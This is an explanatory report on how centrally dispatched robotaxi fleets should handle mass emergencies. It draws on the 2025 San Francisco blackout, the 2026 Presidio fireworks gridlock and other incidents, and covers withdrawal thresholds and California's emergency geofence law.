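# How centrally dispatched autonomous fleets should allocate service in mass emergencies

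## How a robotaxi fleet is dispatched and what an emergency changes

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Riders order one through an app, as they would an Uber. The operator is the company that runs the cars and is responsible for them. The best known operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A central program, the dispatcher, tracks every car and waiting rider in a city, assigns cars to riders, and directs idle cars to places to wait.

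On an ordinary evening, the dispatch program can usually get a car to a rider within minutes. A disaster, an attack, a blackout or a mass departure can produce many more requests than there are cars. The same program then assigns the cars using rules the operator set beforehand, and those rules determine who gets to leave. If the operator never considered such an emergency, the program uses its rules for ordinary busy periods, such as a Friday night.

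### From request to drop-off

A ride begins with a request, which gives a pickup point and a destination. The dispatcher checks that both are inside the operator's service area, then pairs the request with a particular car, a step called matching. Sending the nearest free car to whoever asked first can waste a lot of driving. In an invented example, car 1 is two minutes from Ana and three from Ben, while car 2 is five minutes from Ana and twelve from Ben. If Ana asks first and gets car 1, Ben waits twelve minutes, and their waits total fourteen. A dispatcher that holds both requests for a few seconds can send car 2 to Ana and car 1 to Ben, for a total of eight. Ana then waits three minutes longer and Ben nine minutes less, so even routine matching trades one person's time against another's.

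The car then drives empty to the pickup point, collects its riders and takes them to their destination. If no request is waiting nearby, the dispatcher may reposition the car by sending it empty to a place where requests are likely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, and that 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were moving into new territory, but says the data are not enough to tell. Some of those empty miles are drives to pick people up, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the fleet is in reserve.

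The cars run on batteries, so the dispatcher must also keep taking some out of service to charge. The operator therefore always has fewer cars on the road than it owns.

When a car's software cannot settle how to proceed, for instance at an odd junction or a blocked lane, the car sends a question to remote assistance, the staff who answer such questions from a distance. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California over the same three months, about 4 for every 100 rides. That is an average of roughly 73 an hour across the state. An operator can easily staff for that rate, but it is harder to cope when hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same ten minutes. This happened when traffic lights failed in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that a backlog of requests delayed the answers.

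Two quantities describe what a fleet can do under pressure. Cycle time is the time a vehicle needs to load, drive out, unload and return for the next riders. Throughput is the number of people the whole fleet moves per hour:

throughput = cars in service × riders per trip × 60 ÷ cycle time in minutes

A hypothetical fleet of 300 cars, with two riders per trip and a cycle time of 40 minutes, moves 900 people an hour. If traffic jams stretch the cycle to two hours, the fleet loses two thirds of its capacity without losing any cars, and moves only 300 people an hour.

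A shortage of cars can itself lengthen the cycle. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, notes that in everyday service, too few cars in a city mean longer waits and longer drives to the pickup. If idle cars are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square kilometre, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1 ÷ (2√ρ) kilometres. In a hypothetical service area of 400 square kilometres, that average is 0.5 kilometres with 400 idle cars and 2.5 kilometres with 16, so each car spends more of its time driving empty. The dispatcher can avoid this waste by assigning each newly freed car to a nearby rider, but then people in districts where few trips end may wait for hours.

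### The main fleets in late 2026

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at 4,000 cars in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In mid-November, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) put Waymo's markets at 15 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13.

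National fleet totals matter little in an emergency, because only the cars already in the city can respond quickly. Waymo does not publish city fleet sizes, but Bloomberg has estimated them, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports those estimates as of 1 September. Most are lower bounds, so the densities calculated from them in the last column are rough.

| Area | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
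|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | 0.8 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 | 0.6 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 | 0.8 |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 | 0.4 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 150 | 0.3 |

Houston, a metropolitan area of more than seven million people on a hurricane coast, had somewhat over fifty cars. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a later expansion, in late October, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Unless the fleets there grew as fast as the territory, each car now has more ground to cover.

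The other large fleets are Chinese. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its results filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026); its connected service area in Guangzhou covers over 1,000 square kilometres. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries and more than 60 cities on 31 July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Some of these may be driverless buses or street sweepers, which WeRide also makes. Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

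Hubbard puts Waymo's California service in September at about 51,000 rides a day, or at most about 24 for each of the 2,100 or more cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go's cars in the Chinese city of Wuhan averaged 20 rides a day at their peak. A fair first guess is therefore that a local fleet delivers about one ride per car per hour on a normal day, nights included.

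### What changes when there are no drivers

On a platform with human drivers, a higher fare or a bonus may bring more people out to drive. Once a robotaxi operator has recalled the cars that are charging or under repair, the number of cars is fixed for days at least, because bringing more from another city takes time and they may lack the maps or permits to work there. Raising the fare changes who rides but adds no cars. However, a robotaxi fleet does not lose drivers who leave to look after their own families and homes, as many human drivers will in a real disaster.

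A driverless fleet also has no drivers who can refuse a trip. Some human drivers avoid certain districts at night or turn down short fares, but a dispatcher can send a driverless car to any address in the service area. That could make a driverless fleet fairer than one with drivers, if its rules are fair. But the fleet also loses a driver's ability to improvise. A taxi driver can let a fifth person squeeze in, follow a police officer's shouted directions across a car park, or notice that a frail passenger needs help getting to the door. Driverless cars still misread situations that most drivers would understand. Potter describes how three Waymo cars drove into a closed stretch of Route 101 on 5 November 2026, and how another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

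The aftermath shows how one rule can affect every car at once. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet. In June Waymo had recalled all 3,871 cars on its fifth-generation driving system because they might enter closed construction lanes at speed, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Human drivers make different mistakes in an emergency, and some get it right, whereas cars running the same software will tend to get the same thing right or wrong everywhere. A correction to that software can also reach every car.

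A shared fault can also take many cars out of service within minutes. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan roads. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 vehicles were affected, and local reports that passengers were stuck inside for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some riders did not want to step out into fast traffic.

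Baidu had published no cause for the Wuhan outage by early September, as FintecDaily notes. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the link between the cars and the company's servers probably failed, not the driving software. A later commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost link as fact and adds that it triggered a built-in instruction to stop on the spot. China's regulators seem to take the possibility of a lost connection seriously. According to 凤凰网, a draft national standard completed in June requires cars to handle one safely by themselves.

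Caixin Global reported that the Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 cars in late 2024. If the officer's count is about right, the fault stopped perhaps a tenth of them. The next day Apollo Go suspended every car in the city, and riders could not order one again until August, at first only in outlying districts. The suspension took away far more service than the fault did. An emergency plan therefore has to allow for a deliberate suspension of the whole fleet as well as for breakdowns.

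### Three kinds of emergency

The cause of an emergency matters less to a dispatcher than how much warning there is, which way people want to travel, and what stops working at the same time.

Disruptions such as blackouts and attacks come without notice. In a blackout, trains stop and offices empty, so people travel from the centre to homes all over the city, while some who depend on powered medical equipment head for places that still have electricity. After an attack, most people want to get away from the scene, but parents drive towards schools and relatives towards hospitals, against the flow. These disruptions also affect systems that a robotaxi fleet needs. Traffic lights go dark, and the cars need remote assistance more often. Mobile networks become congested, or lose power once their batteries run down, which can cut off both the cars and riders' phones. Depots without backup power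 cannot charge the cars. After an attack, police also close streets at short notice, and for a while nobody knows whether the danger is over.

A mass departure from one place happens when a stadium empties, a festival ends early or a train station closes with thousands of people inside. The operator may have a timetable or no warning at all, but it knows where the demand is and roughly how large it can get. Everyone leaves from one point for many destinations, so the cars must come back empty. The rest of the city works normally, but around the exit crowds fill the road, police put up barriers and the local phone network slows. Kerb space can then limit throughput more than fleet size does. With ten loading spaces and two minutes per car (again invented numbers), 300 cars an hour can load, and sending 600 only lengthens the jam.

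An evacuation with warning gives the most time. The US National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds, and a warning about 36 hours before. Some wildfires also allow a day or more, but the fire that destroyed Paradise, California, in 2018 reached the town within about two hours of starting, so residents had to evacuate with as little notice as they would have in an attack. Evacuees travel out of the threatened zone, on trips much longer than usual and often to places beyond the operator's service area. Outbound roads jam early. Severe weather can then stop the fleet from operating. In May 2026 Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after trouble with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Because a fleet may be unavailable during the storm, its usefulness depends on how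 many people it can move beforehand. The November freeway restriction, while it lasts, also keeps Waymo's riders off the roads that carry most long-distance evacuation traffic.

One event can fit more than one of these patterns. A hurricane begins as an evacuation with warning and often ends as a blackout, and a bomb threat at a stadium is both an attack scare and a mass departure. An operator that chooses dispatch rules by the name of the event will therefore apply the wrong ones at some point.

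### The decisions, in order

The dispatcher assigns cars within seconds, which leaves no time for a committee to decide who gets them. The operator therefore has to settle the following questions beforehand, listed roughly in the order they come up in an emergency.

1. Whether to keep serving. Cars that block streets or strand their riders do more harm than cars in a depot, but a withdrawal also abandons people who had counted on a ride.
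2. Whose orders to follow. Under California's new rules, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains, emergency officials can direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Other instructions may come from police at a junction, or from two agencies that disagree.
3. How many people the fleet can move in the time available, and whom it cannot reach. Without this number an operator may promise the city something it cannot deliver.
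4. What to charge. Ordinary software may raise fares automatically when requests outnumber cars, and unless somebody has decided otherwise it will do so in a disaster.
5. Who goes first. If the fare no longer sorts the queue, some other rule must, whether by order of request, by danger or by medical need.
6. Which car goes where. The fastest way to move the most people can leave whole districts without a car, so the operator must decide how much speed to give up for them.

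## Recognising an emergency and deciding whether to keep serving

In an emergency, an operator can keep its full service running, restrict it, or withdraw its cars from the streets. It can restrict service by running fewer cars, closing part of the service area, or avoiding certain roads, as Waymo has done with freeways since November.

Withdrawal is less cautious than it looks, because several hundred cars cannot leave the streets at once and some of them have people inside. The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 shows this difficulty best, because both the operator and the city filed accounts of it with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses robotaxi passenger service.

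### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

A fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of the city on the last Saturday before Christmas. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it can go.

The timeline below combines three sources. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. The city replied in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote for itself and the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story, quotes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra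 Mawakana.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| about 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| about 3:00 | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
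| 4:00 | Waymo's press team says the cars are still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| about 5:00 | Requests for remote assistance climb far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out for 7th and Natoma; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:32 | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks one unit | SFMTA |
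| 5:46 | The mayor texts Mawakana about the blocked fire truck | Mass Transit |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher calling about the Grant Avenue car is still on hold | SFMTA |
| about 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalls | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city's reports of stuck cars peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 | Mawakana texts that all cars have pulled over or are heading back | Mass Transit |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

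Almost six hours passed between the first dark signals and the suspension. A footnote in Waymo's filing attributes the 3 p.m. recall to the loss of power at its own facilities, so the recall was not an early response to the traffic. The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a March hearing held by city supervisors, says that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and that Waymo suspended service around the time this became clear. Waiting made some sense at 1 p.m., because a blackout that will end in half an hour does not justify emptying the streets. By 5 p.m., the cars had been encountering dark signals for five hours, which was better evidence than PG&E's estimates.

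### Stops, cars and delayed ambulances

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars operated in the area without power at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppage events, California's term for stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to fetch it.

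The filing counts 1,593 stops by the 829 Waymo robotaxis that were there. It counts each stop separately, even when the same car stopped more than once, so the county transportation authority, SFCTA, is wrong to write that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". The average is 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have had none and others several. Waymo also points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that the data alone cannot always show whether a car needed the help it got. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits the filing, since 4% of the 1,593 stops is about 64.

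The filing gives no durations for the stops. If all of them ended just after the two-minute mark, Waymo's cars stood still for about 53 car-hours in total, and if the average was 15 minutes, the total was about 400. The 96% figure fits either total, because a car that blocks a junction for forty minutes and then drives off counts as one that cleared itself. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

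In the city's records, SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stuck Waymo cars blocked the city's Muni buses or trams, delaying one Muni vehicle by 41 minutes. First responders moved cars out of the way in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

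SFMTA concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. Emergency calls were up by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis. SFMTA also thinks the figure of 42 is a serious undercount, since staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. Both points are fair, but the delays to the ambulance and the fire crews are harder to dispute, because dispatchers logged them by the minute as they happened.

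### How the queue for remote assistance grows

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called what happened an "operational management failure". Some arithmetic shows how cars can jam a city even when each behaves as designed.

In this example, with invented numbers, 800 cars are driving through a blackout. Each meets a dark signal every 10 minutes of driving and requests help at 25% of them, so the fleet sends 20 requests a minute. Staff can clear only 10 a minute. The backlog initially grows by 10 cars a minute, and after ten minutes about 90 cars are waiting. Waiting cars meet no new signals, so the fleet sends fewer requests as more cars stop. The backlog settles when 400 cars are waiting and 400 are moving. Each request then takes about 40 minutes to be answered.

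If the cars asked at only 5% of dark signals, they would send 4 requests a minute and almost none would wait. In general, once requests exceed what staff can clear,

cars standing still = cars on the road − (requests cleared per minute × minutes between dark signals ÷ share of signals at which a car asks)

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
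| 5% | almost none | seconds |
| 12.5% | the tipping point | starts to grow |
| 15% | 133 | 13 minutes |
| 25% | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 50% | 600 | 60 minutes |

The bracketed part of the formula is the number of cars the staff can keep moving. At 25% it is 400, however many cars the operator has on the road. An operator with 800 cars could park half of them and lose almost no service, because with all 800 on the road about half would be stopped at any time, blocking junctions. It should park somewhat more than half, since requests come in bursts. This is a strong argument for restricting a fleet early. It also explains why the city's reports could peak after Waymo suspended rides: an empty car driving home through dark streets requests help as often as one with a passenger, so the queue shortens only when cars are parked.

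A control room can easily miss a backlog of stopped cars if its screens only compare the rate at which requests arrive with the rate at which staff clear them. Once 400 cars are standing still, both rates are 10 a minute, so the system appears to be in balance. Somebody therefore has to watch the number of cars waiting.

Waymo has since changed several of these numbers. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and reduces their requests. At the March hearing, its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Suppose this cuts the share in the example from 25% to 5%. If staff mark the region after ten minutes, the backlog clears in about 15 minutes. If they wait until 400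 cars are standing still, it takes nearly an hour, unless the update also releases the cars already waiting.

An early alarm is therefore important. Waymo says it now has one, which goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. An alarm that counted the dead signals themselves would go off sooner. On 20 December the cars were detecting dead signals from noon, but the surge in requests came at about 5 p.m.

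Batching would also help, because if each answer released three cars on average, the same staff would clear 30 requests a minute, more than the whole fleet sends. But an assistant can only tell every car approaching a junction that its signal is dead, not that the way is clear, because that changes by the second.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that poor handling of the queue can make delays grow far beyond what a staff shortage would cause, and notes that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff should start with the car at the head of a line, since those behind it can't move until it does, or with a car in front of an ambulance. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since set up a kind of triage for operational problems.

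Smith argues that a car may not deserve its "level 4" classification if it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not. Level 4 is the engineering standard's grade for cars that can get themselves to safety without a person taking over. Four hundred cars waiting at the kerb would still delay their riders by 40 minutes each, but ambulances could get past.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, would go further and let the cars proceed without the extra confirmation, according to Mass Transit. Whether that is wise depends on how often the assistants refuse, which Waymo's filing doesn't include. Waymo says in its blog post on the outage that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If assistants refuse one request in a thousand, dropping the check adds little risk, but if they refuse one in twenty, a blackout on that scale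 could send dozens of cars into junctions at the wrong moment.

It is also unclear how well the fixes have worked. In the spring of 2026 Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, told federal regulators that the city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had improved", according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. The next mass failure in the city did not involve traffic lights.

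### The Presidio on 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, which the city launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Many watched from the Presidio, a large park at the southern end of the bridge with few roads out. The bridge was closed, and when the show ended, everyone tried to leave at once.

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people also lost mobile phone service. Koopman pointed out to the station that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars that get stuck at the same time. (The Voice of San Francisco gives the number as about 70.)

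Some of the cars then ran out of charge where they stood, and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo confirmed this but did not say how many cars were involved (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). One line of stalled cars blocked Edie Road, a key connection inside the park.

People disagree about how much of the gridlock was Waymo's fault. Uber told the city's supervisors that at 9 p.m. 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or slower, twice as bad as during a busy air show the previous October, and it blamed obstructions by Waymo. Uber competes with Waymo for riders, and its figures show that traffic was terrible but don't show who caused it. More people had come than the city expected, many in their own cars. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider keeping Waymo off the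 streets during major events, but he also called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". In a letter to the state quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Mayor Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars were already struggling before the fireworks began, and that by the end they had stopped in travel lanes and trapped Muni shuttles in the jam.

If the letter is right about the early trouble, the operator needed to act before the fireworks, because no way of handling requests afterwards would have got the cars out of a full park. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the roads out carry 1,000 vehicles an hour. Sending in 200 empty robotaxis to pick up 400 people adds 12 minutes to the time it takes to clear the park, whereas ten shuttle buses could carry the same 400 people and add less than a minute. A dispatcher that responds only to requests will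 still send the robotaxis in, because a crowd of people asking for rides looks profitable. The operator should cap the number of cars inside the park beforehand and direct riders to walk to pickup points outside the bottleneck.

It can prevent dead batteries with a similar rule. If a standing car uses 3 kilowatts for its computers and heating, needs 4 kilowatt-hours to get back to a charger, and might be stuck for three hours, it should not enter with less than 13 kilowatt-hours. (These are invented numbers too.)

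### A fire, a shooting and a flood

Some emergencies affect only a few streets and give the operator only minutes to respond. On 1 March 2026 a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin, Texas. The Austin Chronicle reports that, according to officials who later briefed the city council, the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. and about eight minutes later a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, blocking an ambulance, which took another route. Firefighters then set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymo cars lined up at a nearby junction, with ambulances queuing behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars through, but the cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance.

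The ambulance service said the blockage had no "significant impact to patient care", according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). There is no reason to doubt that, but another route happened to be available. Officials had expected the company to keep its cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. They said the exclusion zone came late and was much smaller.

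In August 2025, the highway patrol was turning traffic around near a fire in Redwood City, south of San Francisco, when a Waymo car carrying a passenger could not turn around. Remote assistance could not free it either. A Waymo employee called 911 to ask whether officers could drive the car away and arrange a ride for the passenger, and a highway patrol officer eventually drove it to safety. Briefly's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, which excerpts a TechCrunch investigation, reports at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymo cars during emergencies. In both Redwood City and Austin, the operator needed only to keep its cars out of a few blocks or off one road and quickly remove those already there, so withdrawing the whole fleet from the city would have been pointless.

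Storms usually give more warning. Waymo suspended service in whole markets because of weather in May, but it was still running in San Francisco in November when heavy rain flooded parts of the city with up to three feet of water and several of its cars stalled in traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). When only some streets flood, blocking those streets in the dispatch system is better than suspending service across the city, as long as somebody updates the map as the water rises.

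### The case for withdrawing and the case for staying

The main argument for withdrawal is that the harm from continued service falls on people who never chose to use it. A cancelled trip usually harms a rider less than a 40-minute ambulance delay harms a patient. The operator is also badly placed to judge this trade-off, because it sees every ride it provides but hears about a blocked ambulance only if somebody gets through on the hotline.

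In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith argues for keeping robotaxis in service. Smith says that keeping them away from major events might be a short-term fix in some situations, but a city still has to get a janitor home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician to the hospital. Telling them to come back when things work better "actually isn't an option". This argument gets stronger as robotaxis replace other transport, because people in a city that has lost most of its human taxi drivers have little to fall back on if the fleet shuts down in every emergency.

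The need for transport was a weaker reason to keep serving in December 2025, when San Francisco still had human drivers and a transit system. Stuck robotaxis blocked seven Muni vehicles, whose passengers would have arrived sooner if Waymo had parked its cars. The need for transport is therefore a reason to keep a car in service only if it can still move.

The benefits and harms of serving during the blackout can be compared only very roughly. At about one ride per car per hour, several hundred cars would have provided a few thousand rides between noon and 5 p.m. The city's timed records show one direct interference with a fire crew in that period, though dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. After 5 p.m., cars held up an ambulance and another fire crew within twenty minutes of each other. Noon would have been too early to withdraw the fleet, and 5:55 p.m. was too late. It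 would probably have been best to reduce the fleet in the early afternoon and keep reducing it as the lights stayed dark. That would have kept most of the useful service and left far fewer cars to clear from the streets at dusk.

### Triggers that a control room can observe

An operator should base these decisions on measurable thresholds, because people under pressure tend to wait for one more update. The thresholds below are illustrative starting points and do not come from any operator. Each company would have to adjust them by replaying past events. They apply to the affected area, not automatically to the whole city.

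| What the control room sees | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signals | 20 junctions within half an hour | Not on this ground alone |
| Cars waiting over two minutes for remote assistance | 2% of those on the road | 10%, or still rising ten minutes after a restriction |
| Wait on the first-responder hotline | One minute | Five minutes |
| Cars out of contact for over a minute | 2% | 10% |
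| Traffic in a place with few exits | Slower than 10 miles per hour, or a large event due to end within two hours | At a standstill, or an exit has closed |
| Water on the road | Close each flooded street | Flooding spreads faster than staff can update the map |
| Shooting, explosion or fire | Send no more cars within 1,000 feet | Clear the cars already there, and widen the zone if the danger is moving |

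If none of the thresholds is met, the fleet carries on as normal. A restriction should start automatically, because it is easy to reverse. The duty manager should decide whether to withdraw from a large area, but if they have not decided within, say, five minutes, the withdrawal goes ahead. Orders from public authorities, including those under California's new rules, override all of this.

The hotline belongs in the table because it may be an operator's only way to learn that its cars are blocking an ambulance. SFCTA reports that the surge in remote-assistance requests on 20 December also slowed hotline responses. The hotline therefore needs its own staff, who cannot be reassigned to remote assistance.

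The conditions for resuming service should be stricter than those for suspending it. If service resumes as soon as a reading drops below its threshold, the returning cars can push it back up. The operator can avoid this by waiting for half an hour of good readings, then bringing back a quarter of the cars at a time. It should also ignore forecasts of when the power will return and wait until it does.

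### Withdrawing with riders aboard

Once an operator decides to withdraw, it should stop accepting requests and immediately tell everyone waiting, so they can look for another way home while one is still available. If a rider's car is only a few minutes away on a clear route, completing the pickup is usually better than leaving the rider stranded.

Empty cars should park in the nearest legal space away from junctions, hydrants, bus stops and fire stations. They should not all return to the depot, because they could block the streets around it and a depot without power cannot charge them. In December a widely shared video showed a jam of Waymo cars outside the company's depot. Waymo says it told its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back in waves. That is the right approach, but it works much better before the streets are full.

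Cars with riders should normally finish the trip. Waymo's incident-response manager told the supervisors that it did not cancel trips in progress in December because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely. But some destinations will be unreachable or inside the danger zone. A person should then call the rider and offer a choice of nearby places to get out, preferably lit and indoors. The rider should step out onto a pavement, not into the middle of a fast road as in Wuhan. A rider who uses a wheelchair or is travelling with small children may not be able to get out without help, so field staff should go to those cars first.

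When a car cannot proceed, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts on, although they may leave if they judge it best. This advice works in a traffic jam but could be fatal near a wildfire. The operator therefore needs a separate instruction for fire, smoke, rising water and gunfire that tells riders to get out and which way to go. It also needs staff who can reach them within minutes if the phone network fails. Calling 911 to ask for a driver, as in Redwood City, relies on emergency services when they have the least time to spare.

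## Following the orders of public authorities

A public authority's order overrides an operator's own thresholds. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer or 911 dispatcher in California has been able to close an area to a robotaxi fleet with a single message. No official has an equally simple way to summon the cars. The law therefore does much more to clear robotaxis from a street than to use them in an evacuation.

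### Emergency geofences in California

The power comes from Assembly Bill 1777, which Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) described as a direct response to problems with driverless cars in San Francisco. Its text is now part of the state's Vehicle Code and appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted matching rules on 28 April 2026.

Any "emergency response official" can order an emergency geofence. These officials include dispatchers, police officers and first responders, and the definition allows for others. The official doesn't need a particular rank or the approval of whoever commands the scene. The official's message must identify a place, tell driverless cars to leave or avoid it because of an emergency, and state for how long. Officials can extend that time.

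The place can be a single point, such as an address or a junction, so the operator may have to decide how far away to keep its cars. After the Austin shooting, officials said they had expected about 1,000 feet, which is a reasonable radius to use until the official gives another.

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the operator must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The law sets no limit on how long the cars then take to leave, and a car stuck in traffic may need half an hour.

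The law is less clear about when the cars may return. California DMV (2026) dropped draft wording that would have kept driverless cars out until the agency that closed the area let them back in, after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute (*Final Statement of Reasons*). Under the final text, a geofence expires at its set time unless an official extends it. But the DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that cars may not enter "for the duration of the incident". An operator can satisfy both versions by calling the agency that closed the area shortly before the geofence expires and keeping its cars away until somebody confirms that the incident is over. If nobody answers, the operator should apply its own conditions for resuming service.

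The geofence power has a gap that matters in a mass emergency. The statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which doesn't describe a fireworks show. On 4 July, three days after the law took effect, San Francisco would have had a weak case for using a geofence to keep robotaxis out of the Presidio before the show, the only time it would have helped much.

The other gap is that agencies have to opt in. After an agency notifies the company that it wants to send geofencing messages, the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A fire department that starts this process during a fire may not get the information in time to use it. Operators should therefore contact every agency in their service area now, without waiting for a notice.

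### Telephone lines, overrides and the mayor's letter

The statute also requires an emergency telephone line that a person must answer within 30 seconds. That person must know where the company's cars are and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. First responders at a car must be able to reach such a person just as quickly through a voice link in the car. These duties did not yet apply during the December blackout, when emergency dispatchers waited on hold.

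If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it, but the statute does not require every car to have one. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars have an override, whereas Zoox makes a vehicle without a steering wheel. The override clause leaves out ambulance crews, although they can order a geofence. In a city whose ambulance service is separate from its fire department, the operator should train ambulance crews anyway, since a stuck robotaxi may well be blocking an ambulance.

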